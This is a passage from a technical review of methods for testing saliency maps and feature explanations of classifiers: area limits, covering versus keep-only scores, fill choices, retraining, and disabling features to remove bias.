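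Of 15 attribution methods, 12 beat the random map on 200 photographs in which AI had changed one part, and 8 beat it on 60 photographs generated entirely by AI. The edge map did not beat the random map on either set, although edges had done well on composition. The centre map did slightly worse than the random map on the generated photographs.

Fewer than 12 methods might have beaten a different control. On the partly changed photographs, the centre map led the random map by 0.037, although the interval included zero. Two of the 12 methods led the random map by only 0.045 and 0.051, so they might not have beaten the centre map in a direct comparison. Kuturin and colleagues also stress that beating a trivial control doesn't make a heatmap faithful.

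The detector's starting score also mattered. An earlier version of the detector judged 96 of 100 partly changed photographs to be real, and on those photographs no heatmap beat the random one. Kuturin and colleagues attribute this to the detector, because a heatmap has little to explain when the score is negative and nearly constant. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) handles a related problem by comparing two sets of images only where the detector started with similar scores. Giving every group the same pictures in an edit experiment removes this problem from comparisons between groups, but not from comparisons between two models.

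Kuturin and colleagues also measured how well the maps located the part that AI had changed. The measure was average precision, which approaches 1 when a map ranks the changed pixels above all others. With the earlier detector, the centre map scored 0.501 and the best of the researchers' own maps 0.483, a difference well within the margin of error. Splitting the photographs by the size of the change gave a different picture:

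| Share of the picture changed | Number of scenes | Heatmap's lead over the centre map (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 4 | −0.025 (−0.074 to 0.011) |
| 1% to 5% | 71 | 0.098 (0.026 to 0.169) |
| 5% to 15% | 113 | −0.031 (−0.087 to 0.028) |
| 15% to 35% | 80 | −0.072 (−0.125 to −0.023) |
| Over 35% | 16 | −0.160 (−0.238 to −0.093) |

The heatmap beat the centre map only on small changes. A large change nearly always includes the centre of the picture, so the centre map, which is just a blob in the middle, locates it without any information about the detector. The centre map's score rose from 0.310 on changes of 1% to 5% to 0.884 on the largest ones. Size may not be the only reason, since one image generator made 78 of the 101 photographs in the 1% to 5% group, and it often altered pixels outside the part it was supposed to change.

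The researchers tested overlap and did not study whether the maps help people. But the same problem would arise if annotators could cover half of a picture. The middle half of a picture will often contain the main object, so under a generous limit an explanation has little chance to do better than this control.

### Where differences between explanations appear

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, asked 62 online workers whether partly hidden faces were angry or happy. The workers could also answer "I don't know". They saw only the pixels that an attribution method had ranked as most important to an emotion classifier. Each face appeared ten times in a row, with 5%, 6%, 8%, 11%, 15%, 19%, 26%, 34%, 45% and finally 60% of its pixels. Each percentage is about 1.3 times the one before, because people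 tend to perceive ratios more than absolute differences.

The experiment compared three methods: the plain gradient, layerwise relevance propagation, and guided backpropagation. Layerwise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each neuron. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back.

Accuracy was as low as 20% with the fewest pixels, mainly because people often answered "I don't know". When more than 45% of the pixels were shown, people recognised the emotion reliably whichever method had ranked the pixels. The methods differed most at around 15%, where guided backpropagation gave the highest accuracy and the plain gradient the lowest. If Biessmann and Refiano had shown only the 60% versions, they would have found no difference in accuracy.

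They also ran the classifier on the same partly hidden faces. Its accuracy did not clearly rank the methods and peaked at about 30% of the pixels. An area that separates explanations well for people may therefore not separate them well for a model, and an experimenter who sets a limit from the model's scores alone could choose the wrong one.

The differences between methods may have been larger than the experiment suggests. Each worker saw every face once per method and had seen 60% of it by the end of each series, so workers could remember some answers when a face came back. The random order kept this from favouring one method, but remembered answers probably made the methods look more alike. The experiment also had no control that revealed random parts of the face or only its edges, so guided backpropagation might have won by revealing the outlines of the mouth and eyes, which help people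 recognise an expression whether or not the classifier uses them.

### Asking people to make small changes

An experimenter can ask people to change as little as possible instead of imposing a limit. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* tested the effect of this request by randomly dividing 42 computer science students into two groups of 21. Everyone edited the same 50 mislabelled digits, but the researchers asked only one group to make "the smallest possible changes needed".

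The researchers measured each edit by summing the brightness changes over all pixels, Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, and by a version that gives large changes more weight. By both measures, the group told to make minimal changes made significantly smaller edits (p < 0.001). Their edits were still larger than those of three algorithms designed to keep changes small, and far larger than the smallest change that would have been enough for the program.

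The limit on edits should leave room for the smallest edit that makes sense to a person, because people edit in meaningful parts. In a pilot with five people and simple drawings, the program had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, and people added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels in ways a viewer would hardly notice. A strict limit on pixels could rule out the rotor blades, even though they are the kind of edit an explanation might suggest.

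Larger edits may also be more reliable. When the researchers averaged all 42 people's versions of each digit into one image, the program's mean confidence in the correct digit was 0.94, compared with 0.66 for the best algorithm. The published comparison between the two groups covers only edit size, so it's unclear whether the students who made smaller changes also succeeded less often.

A price on each change is a compromise between a request and a fixed limit. One of the algorithms in the study chooses the edited image x′ that minimises

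(p(x′) − t)² + λ Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

where p is the program's confidence in the desired label, t is the target confidence and λ is the price of a change. An experimenter could pay participants on the same principle, with a bonus for success and a deduction for every percent of the picture they alter. People could then make a large edit when they thought it worthwhile. The drawback is that their results would depend partly on how much they cared about the money.

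### Setting the limit

A pilot should show which limits are too loose and which are too tight. Before choosing their range, Biessmann and Refiano ran trials to find how many pixels people need to detect an emotion at all and how many let most people name it correctly. For an edit experiment, the pilot should include a group without explanations, because if that group nearly always succeeds at a given limit, explanations have little room to improve the results. It should also include an oracle explanation, because if people fail even with that, the limit is probably too tight.

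The experimenter should then fix the limit, or the set of limits, before the main experiment. Otherwise they can easily report whichever area favours a method. With five independent tests at the 5% level, an explanation that has no effect has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. Tests on nested regions are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Kuturin and colleagues fixed their size groups and the score for an empty heatmap in advance.

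People don't always change as much as the limit allows, so researchers should report the area each group actually changed. They should also compare each guided region with a random region of the same size. If the limit is 30% and someone changes 12%, comparing the result with a random region of 30% would make the person's choice look worse than it was.

An area limit does little to stop trial and error when people can see the classifier's response. If each blind attempt has a 5% chance of changing the label, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. An experimenter can cap the number of attempts, or at least count them and compare the groups after the same number. A short time limit favours explanations that people can read quickly, while with unlimited time the control group may catch up by experimenting. The students who edited digits worked at their own pace and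 could reset a picture at any time, but the software logged their strokes. With such a log and the time of each success, an experimenter can check whether an explanation helped people succeed more often or only sooner.

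## Covering a region or showing only that region

When the region is limited to 15% of a photograph, an experimenter can either cover it or show only that region. These are different tests, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Three things called highlighting

"Highlighting" can mean three operations. Colouring a region, as a saliency map does, draws a person's eye to it but leaves the model's input unchanged. The person still sees the rest of the picture, so they may answer correctly without using the coloured part. Showing only the region removes everything else, so anything a person or model recognises must come from the region or its outline. Biessmann and Refiano's workers saw the angry and happy faces this way. Telling the model to attend to a region changes how it computes its output, so the result no longer describes the original model.

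Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, built a system that comes close to directing where a model attends. One network selects parts of a picture and replaces the rest with noise of the same average brightness and contrast. A classifier trained together with this network then labels the result. On ImageNet, this classifier was right on 68.0% of the masked pictures and 69.8% of the full ones, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary classifier of the same design. Because it was trained on masked pictures, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the ordinary classifier would do with the same regions. Formby and colleagues also point out that their masks show enough evidence for the prediction, but not everything that contributed to it.

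### The covering score and the keep-only score

Let f(x) be the model's score for its original class on the full image x. For a region R, the two scores are

covering score: C(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

keep-only score: K(R) = f(x with only R shown)

Suppose a photograph of a dog has only two informative regions, the face and the body. One model gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if either region is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Another model gives 0.9 only if both regions are visible and 0.1 otherwise. The numbers are invented.

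| | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Face covered | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Covering score of the face | 0 | 0.8 |
| Keep-only score of the face | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the face or the body alone is enough for the model's prediction, the prediction survives covering either region or showing only that region. If the model needs both, either edit destroys the prediction. The covering score therefore measures whether a region is necessary, and the keep-only score measures whether it is sufficient. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) formally defines these ideas and calls an explanation complete if it is both necessary and sufficient.

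The scores can also rank two correct explanations of the same output differently. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the model is confident only if a head and a body are visible. One saliency map marks the whole left dog, and another marks both heads, which have the same total area. Covering the left dog leaves the right one visible, so the first map has a covering score of 0. Showing only the left dog gives it a keep-only score of 0.9. Covering both heads might lower the model's score from 0.9 to 0.1, for a covering score of 0.8, while showing only the heads might give a keep-only score of 0.3. The map of the heads then scores higher on the covering test, and the map of the left dog scores higher on the keep-only test.

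With real classifiers, a picture often has several regions that are each sufficient for the prediction. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches each picture for minimal sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's score when everything else is blurred, and one picture can have several such sets. The smallest sufficient region can look very different from the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. In an example from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), parts of a seal's face with the whiskers were enough for a classifier to label the picture "seal" with over 90% confidence, although a person would struggle to recognise the animal from them. Removing all the evidence for "seal" required removing a much larger region.

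### A keep-only test with 3,200 people

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, ran a keep-only test on people instead of a model. They based it on Peekaboom, an online game in which one player reveals parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In their version, an attribution method selected the parts to reveal, and about 3,200 online workers guessed.

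The pictures were 300 photographs of 30 dishes from the Food101 dataset and 950 photographs of 95 kinds of animal. Four attribution methods ranked the pixels of each picture by their importance to a ResNet-50 classifier, and a random ranking served as a control. A worker first saw the top 5% of the pixels and chose between the correct label, several wrong ones and "I don't know". After a wrong answer or "I don't know", the worker saw more pixels, but never a saliency map. Each worker judged 20 pictures for $0.50 or 40 yen, and each combination of picture and method received ten judgements.

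For each method, Lu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of the picture shown and computed the area under the curve:

AUC = Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ ½ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)(aᵢ + aᵢ₋₁)

Here r₁, …, rₙ are the shares shown, with r₁ = 0 and rₙ = 1, and aᵢ is the accuracy at share rᵢ. The area is the average accuracy over all shares. If everyone failed below a share of 36% and succeeded above it, the area would be 0.64.

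With five workers per picture, the areas on Food101 were 0.636 for Grad-CAM, 0.470 for guided backpropagation, 0.431 for SmoothGrad, 0.399 for the plain gradient and 0.332 for the random ranking. With ten workers, Grad-CAM scored 0.639 and the random ranking 0.334. The order of the methods stayed the same even when Lu and colleagues used an average of only 0.3 workers per picture. On the animals, Grad-CAM also came first and the random ranking last with any number of workers. Only SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, whose scores were close, changed places. This kind of test can therefore detect large differences between methods with few answers per picture, although workers varied a lot in ability.

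Lu and colleagues compared these results with automatic tests in which the classifier replaced the workers. The table gives the areas for Food101.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, keep-only (higher is better) | 0.639 | 0.469 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.334 |
| Classifier, keep-only (higher is better) | 0.669 | 0.340 | 0.265 | 0.316 | 0.136 |
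| Classifier, covering (lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.140 |

Grad-CAM came first in both keep-only tests and last in the covering test, where it did worse than random. Lu and colleagues treat the workers' results as the ground truth and conclude that the keep-only test is the best automatic substitute for people. But the workers were also doing a keep-only test, so it isn't surprising that the automatic one matched their results. Grad-CAM's rank depended mostly on whether the test showed or covered the region, rather than on whether people or machines did the test.

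### Recognising a region is not the same as explaining a model

The workers had to name what was in the picture, which didn't depend on what the classifier had used. Lu and colleagues mention that a classifier may recognise an aeroplane by the sky around it. A faithful saliency map for that classifier would reveal the sky first, so workers would do badly with it, though they would do well with a map from a program that finds the main object without access to the classifier. The test measures how quickly a ranking of pixels lets people recognise an object. That is one kind of usefulness, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is faithful to the classifier.

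Grad-CAM may also have done better because it reveals connected patches of the picture, while gradient methods tend to pick scattered dots. Its map for ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 cells, so when the method enlarges the map to the size of the picture, the top 10% of pixels form a few patches. People can probably recognise a patch of fried rice more easily than the same number of pixels spread across the plate, and Lu and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason for Grad-CAM's lead.

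The same property could help explain why Grad-CAM came last in the covering test. Removing scattered pixels is much like adding noise to the whole picture, which can confuse a classifier even if the missing pixels held little information. The shape of a map also affects its results in other automatic tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps brought their results level with Grad-CAM's in a removal test with retraining.

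An experimenter could check how much connected patches matter by smoothing every method's map equally, or by adding a control that reveals connected patches of the same size in random places.

### What covering adds to a picture

A covered region still contains pixels, and a classifier may respond to them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called the resulting distortion missingness bias. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, 16 pixels wide, and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. The classifier labelled a flatworm photograph "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they had blacked out. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the new labels usually had little to do with its content. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours had similar effects.

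Missingness bias tends to raise covering scores and lower keep-only scores, whatever the explanation. Subtracting the effect of a random region helps only if the bias is small enough for the explained region and the random one to score differently. Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the ResNet's label changed. Blacking out random patches changed it about as often. The problem may lie in LIME as well as in the test, because LIME also works by covering patches. When they ran LIME with eight different fill colours, its explanations of the same output agreed hardly more than random ones would.

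Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process a picture as a set of patches, so an experimenter can drop a patch instead of painting over it. When Jain and colleagues did this, LIME's explanations of the transformer did clearly better than random ones. Painting over patches can still mislead a transformer, though less than a ResNet. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. After they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its output changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

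Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They replace z, the list of scores the model gives the classes, with Wz + b, and choose W and b so that the corrected output on a randomly covered image matches the model's original output on the full image. This takes little compute, works for models that outsiders can only query, and often did as well as retraining. However, if the model's output on the full image is "tumour", the target remains "tumour" even when the random patches hide the tumour. The correction may therefore also cancel some of the effect of losing real evidence, which a covering test should detect.

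### Retraining and its costs

Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on covered pictures. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) take the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image and replace them with the average colour. They then train a classifier from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method scores.

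"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" shows why retraining matters. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.7% accuracy to 0.5%, while one trained on pictures with the same kind of gaps reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from unfamiliar pictures, not lost information. After retraining, removing the pixels ranked most important by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones.

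The test takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five classifiers on each. Because the test uses a new classifier, it can also give a faithful map a low score. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their faces, and a saliency map correctly marks the faces. If an experimenter removes the faces from all the training pictures, the new classifier can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies. It is then almost as accurate as the original, so the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide an effect, and they remove increasing shares of the picture in the hope that accuracy will drop once all the redundant parts are gone. But a faithful map should not rank the bodies highly if the original classifier ignored them.

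Hooker and colleagues also tried a keep-only version with retraining and found that it separated the methods poorly. Lu and colleagues preferred that version to the covering one because it agreed better with their workers. These findings don't really conflict, because Hooker and colleagues were looking for differences between methods, not agreement with people. They also altered both the training and the test pictures, whereas Lu and colleagues describe testing the retrained classifiers on unaltered pictures. Such pictures are unfamiliar to a classifier that has seen only pictures with gaps.

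### How the outline of a region gives away the class

Retraining introduces another leak, because the new classifier can learn from the shape of the gaps. If an attribution method marks a whole rabbit, removing those pixels leaves a rabbit-shaped hole. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier only on masks, black-and-white images that show which pixels an attribution method selected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with about 85% for a classifier given the full photographs.

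They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the picture after filling. The left side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information the visible pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class. The third is what the mask would still add once the filled picture is known. With a flat fill, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result. This makes a good explanation look worse in a covering test, because accuracy stays high after the object is covered, and better in a keep-only test.

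Rong and colleagues therefore used a fill that is hard to detect. They replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) plus a little noise. They then ranked eight attribution methods by a covering test and by a keep-only test, both with retraining. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a flat fill and 0.61 with the new fill.

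This suggests that much of the disagreement between covering and keep-only results in earlier research came from the fill rather than from the difference between necessity and sufficiency. Some disagreement should remain, and Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable. The improvement was less consistent on Food101, where agreement between the two tests fell slightly without retraining.

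With the new fill, retraining made little difference to the rankings on CIFAR-10. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds without retraining, compared with about 65 minutes with standard retraining.

Outlines can leak information to people as well. An annotator who knows the answer may trace the rabbit's ears, and someone who sees only the hole could then name the animal.

### Flat colour, blur or generated background

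Every fill does more than remove information. A flat colour completely hides a region's contents, but it also creates sharp edges and an obvious outline. *Back to the Baseline*, which tests 11 fills, shows that the choice matters even for a model that only adds up weighted pixels. Setting pixel i to zero changes the model's output by wᵢxᵢ, the pixel's weight times its brightness. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by wᵢ/2 on average. The first fill favours attribution methods that multiply the weight by the brightness, and the second favours those that use the weight alone. A bright pixel with a small weight can correctly rank high under the first fill and low under the second.

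With real image classifiers, the ranking of methods changed greatly with the fill in covering tests but stayed fairly stable in keep-only tests. This stability is weak evidence that the keep-only rankings are right. A keep-only test starts from a picture that is entirely fill, and about 80% of the score accumulated while the pictures were still far from natural. A method that quickly makes the picture look natural again will therefore do well with any fill, whether or not it reveals what the classifier used.

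Blur avoids sharp edges, and Jain and colleagues found that it reduced missingness bias. But they could still roughly tell what many completely blurred pictures showed, and a classifier may too. If so, a region can get a low covering score because the evidence is still there after blurring, and its keep-only score can be too high because the blurred surroundings help the classifier.

One partial correction is to measure the keep-only score from the score of the wholly blurred picture. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, uses blur in both tests and rescales each score as

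(score − score of the blurred picture) / (score of the original − score of the blurred picture)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the original scores 0.9, the blurred picture 0.3 and the region with blurred surroundings 0.6, the rescaled keep-only score is 0.5. The correction removes what the blurred picture reveals by itself, but not what the blur adds in combination with the region.

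Inpainting uses a program to fill the gap with a plausible background. *Inpainting the Gaps* (Badisa and Channappayya, 2024) used it to remove labelled parts of objects from photographs and test explanations of several vision transformers. The inpainted pictures were closer to the originals than pictures with masked pixels, by a standard measure of the distance between datasets. Masking also preserved the outlines of the missing parts. An explanation method called Beyond Intuition did better than competing methods with masking but lost that advantage with inpainting, so part of the advantage probably came from the masks.

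Their study also shows that the deletion check can separate methods more widely than the preservation check. For preservation, they removed the parts that an explanation ranked lowest and counted how often the label stayed the same. For deletion, they removed the highest-ranked parts and counted how often the label changed. For the basic transformer, seven of the eight sets of explanations scored between 98.9% and 99.5% on preservation, so that check barely distinguished them. The same seven ranged from 78.7% to 83.2% on deletion.

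*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses inpainting to explain classifiers that outsiders can only query. A vision-language model lists the things in a picture, such as a beak or feathers. A second program finds the pixels for each, and a third paints them out. Each thing's score is the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original label after the removal, so it is a covering score. For a ResNet-50, removing the highest-scoring thing from each picture lowered confidence by an average of 93.9% of its original value, compared with 84.1% for regions chosen by an earlier method.

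Russo and colleagues argue that the removal, not the fill, caused these falls. They compared the original and edited pictures using the Fréchet inception distance, which is zero when two sets of images have the same overall statistics, and got very low values of 0.76 and 1.20 on two datasets. This is good evidence that the edited pictures look natural as a group, but the fill could still have misled the classifier in particular pictures. The main comparison doesn't include a flat or blurred fill. It also doesn't include random regions of equal area, even though the masks could cover almost the whole picture.

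Inpainting can also put back what it is supposed to remove. Badisa and Channappayya tried several inpainting programs and rejected LaMa because it could restore the missing parts instead of painting background. *OCCAM* uses LaMa, so if LaMa redraws a beak, the beak's covering score will be too low. Rong and colleagues saw generated fill put new patterns on a dog's body and work poorly when most of the picture was missing. This makes it a bad choice for keep-only tests of small regions, where the program has to generate nearly the whole picture. *Back to the Baseline* finds that inpainting still involves a trade-off between removing information and keeping pictures natural.

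Generated fill is probably the best of the three for covering a small object against a simple background, provided that someone checks the edited pictures. Blur or interpolation is safer when the gap is large, with the score of the wholly filled picture reported alongside. In either case, repeating the test with a second fill shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of fill.

### When to use each test

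The covering test fits most guided edits better because it suits questions about what would change an output. The keep-only test is for questions about whether a region contains enough evidence, for example when a doctor plans to check only the part of a scan that an explanation marks.

Either test used alone can miss a serious fault. Suppose a classifier has learned to diagnose pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray as well as from the lungs. Covering the label on a sick patient's X-ray does not change the diagnosis, because the lungs still support it. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that the classifier ignores the label. Showing only the label would reveal the problem if the classifier still diagnosed pneumonia. But this second test would miss the label's influence if the classifier used the label only in combination with a shadow on the lung. In that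 case, covering the label would reveal its influence by removing the diagnosis.

Researchers should also report the two scores separately, because a combined score can hide the difference. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the test of Rong and colleagues and reports a gap score along with the results of removing the most important pixels first and the least important pixels first. In the example of the dog's face and body, the score with only the face shown equals the score with the face covered, whether the model needs both regions or can use either one alone, so the gap is zero in both cases.

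An experiment can ask annotators both to cover the smallest region that changes the label and to reveal the smallest region that preserves it. Someone whose map marks only one of two dogs should do badly at the first task and well at the second, so the experimenter can tell that the map was incomplete rather than wrong.

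## Experiments in which people choose model components to switch off

Switching off a component, unlike covering part of one X-ray, changes how the model processes every later input, and may improve its results on some inputs and worsen them on others. Experimenters usually do this to stop a model from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the image. They then need new data in which the cue no longer predicts the answer, and further data to check whether the model has become worse in other ways.

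Let A(f, D) be the accuracy of model f on dataset D, and let g be the same model after someone has switched off a set of components. The two quantities to report are

gain = A(g, new data) − A(f, new data)

harm = A(f, other data) − A(g, other data)

where the other data covers whatever the model should still be able to do.

Choosing components is usually simpler than rewording a hotel review, which requires guessing what will change the classifier's score. The person choosing only has to decide whether the thing a component responds to should matter for the task, which takes knowledge of the subject, not of the model. Because people normally choose without seeing the effect, they can't succeed by trial and error.

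Without descriptions, people would see only the components' numbers and could do no better than pick at random, so the control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen components. An experimenter could also shuffle the descriptions among the components to test whether their content matters or only their format. If the researchers retrain part of the model after removing components, they also need a control model that they retrain without removing anything.

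### Removing words from a text classifier

The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues used to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had only words as features and no hidden components. The experiment still belongs in this section because removing a word from the classifier's vocabulary affects every input.

After the first ten crowd workers marked words to delete, the researchers trained ten new classifiers, one per worker. Five workers then examined each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

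The choice of posts made a difference. In one version the posts were a random sample. In the other, an algorithm picked posts whose explanations covered as many important words as possible. It gave word j the importance

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is LIME's weight for word j in post i. It then added one post at a time, always the one that brought in the most importance from words not yet covered. Workers who saw these posts removed 200 words on average, against 157 with random posts, and their classifiers did better on the web pages about religion that served as the test. Both groups saw LIME explanations in the same format, so the advantage came from the choice of examples. Workers also agreed with one another to a fair degree: at least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

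Nobody marked words without LIME, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed. Someone reading through the classifier's vocabulary without the explanations might also have removed "Posting".

Another classifier in the same paper shows why harm is hard to interpret. The researchers removed many of the unhelpful words by hand, which raised accuracy on the web pages from 57.3% to 69.0% and lowered it on held-out newsgroup posts from 94.0% to 88.6%. By the formulas above, the gain is 11.7 points and the harm is 5.4 points. But some of the lost accuracy had come from cues that exist only in newsgroups, and the edit was meant to remove those cues.

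### Word clouds for hidden features

People need a description of a neural network's hidden features before they can judge them. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used word clouds. Its classifiers were small convolutional networks for text, each with 30 features, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. A feature responds to every phrase of its length in a text but passes on only its strongest response. Its word cloud shows the phrases that produced these strongest responses in the training texts, with larger type for stronger responses. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

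Ten crowd workers answered each question about a cloud, and the researchers combined the answers by majority vote or by averaging. To disable a feature, they changed the network's last layer to

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of 30 feature values, W holds the weights that connect features to classes, b is a constant for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Q starts as a grid of ones that multiplies W entry by entry, and setting column i of Q to zero disconnects feature i. The researchers then retrained this last layer on the original training data and left the features unchanged. They did all of this with three networks per task and averaged the results.

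Their first experiment tested whether people can tell good features from bad ones. The researchers kept the training sets small, at 500 restaurant reviews and 100 product reviews, so that some features would be poor. For the restaurant reviews, workers rated whether each feature's word cloud conveyed positive or negative sentiment. A feature scored up to 2 if the workers' reading matched the class the network used it for, and as low as −2 if their reading matched the other class. The researchers then ranked the features by score and disabled the top, middle or bottom ten, or two of these groups together.

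Disabling the top and middle groups together reduced performance the most. Disabling the top ten features alone did more damage than disabling the middle ten, and disabling the bottom ten improved performance slightly. Disabling the top and bottom groups together did less damage than disabling the top ten alone, which suggests that the bottom features were hurting the network's performance. On the product reviews, even the bottom ten were of some use. Overall, these results are good evidence that the word clouds and the workers' readings of them carried real information, because the comparison between single groups always removes ten features and varies only their rating. However, the rating isn't purely human because it also uses the network's weights. The results were weaker with a different type of network, whose features word clouds may describe less accurately.

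The second experiment, on gender bias, included classifiers that read biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse. Workers could answer "surgeon", "nurse" or "it could be either", and the researchers disabled a feature unless the majority chose the class that the network used it to predict. They measured bias by how much the rates of false positives and false negatives differed between the genders. The third experiment again used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, with the web pages of Ribeiro and colleagues as new data. The researchers measured performance by the average F1 score over the classes. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of the texts it assigns to that class that belong there.

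| Task and measure | Features disabled, of 30 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: gender gap in false positives (lower is better) | 11.3 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse: gender gap in false negatives (lower is better) | 11.3 | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Religion: F1 on newsgroup posts (higher is better) | 14.3 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Religion: F1 on new web pages (higher is better) | 14.3 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

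In the religion task, many of the word clouds for atheism were full of names of people who had posted in the newsgroup, such as Keith and Schneider, which don't help classify web pages. A sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews gained less. Most of its features were already relevant, but workers chose six for the researchers to disable, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which appears in positive reviews of children's clothes. The classifier's average score on music, mixed-product and restaurant reviews then rose.

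In abusive language detection, where the training data tied mentions of women to abuse, disabling the 12 features that workers rejected made the gender bias worse. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers had correctly judged from the word clouds that these features detected abuse, so the features stayed. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30. This reduced most of the bias but lowered the F1 score by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on another. Neither keeping nor disabling a feature works well when it detects both abuse and gender.

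The published comparisons for the second and third experiments compare the edited classifier with the original, but not with one that had random features disabled, so the smaller last layer or the extra training might account for part of the improvement. Judging every feature also requires many answers from people. BERT has 768 features just before its last layer, so ten answers per feature would mean 7,680 answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that people judge larger components instead.

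### Judging the features of a sparse autoencoder

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to try to avoid features that detect two things at once. They tested their procedure, SHIFT, on a classifier with a severe gender bias.

1. Train the classifier. Pythia-70M, a small language model, converts a biography into a list of numbers, and a linear layer learns to label it "professor" or "nurse". In the training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so gender predicts the label perfectly.
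2. Split the model's activity into features. For each part of the model, a sparse autoencoder writes the activity x as x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x). Here fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is, vᵢ is the feature's fixed direction, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.
3. Find the features that matter. An approximation based on integrated gradients estimates how much the classifier's performance would change if fᵢ were zero. This step selected 67 features.
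4. Judge each one. The judge looks at the texts that activate the feature most and at the words whose probabilities change most without it. A feature that promotes "husband" and "née" is irrelevant to the profession, while one that responds to "RN" and "nurse" is relevant. The verdict was "irrelevant" for 55 of the 67.
5. Set those 55 features to zero and leave the rest of the activity alone, including ε(x).
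6. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same biased biographies.

The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
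|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features off | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features off, chosen by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data (best possible) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

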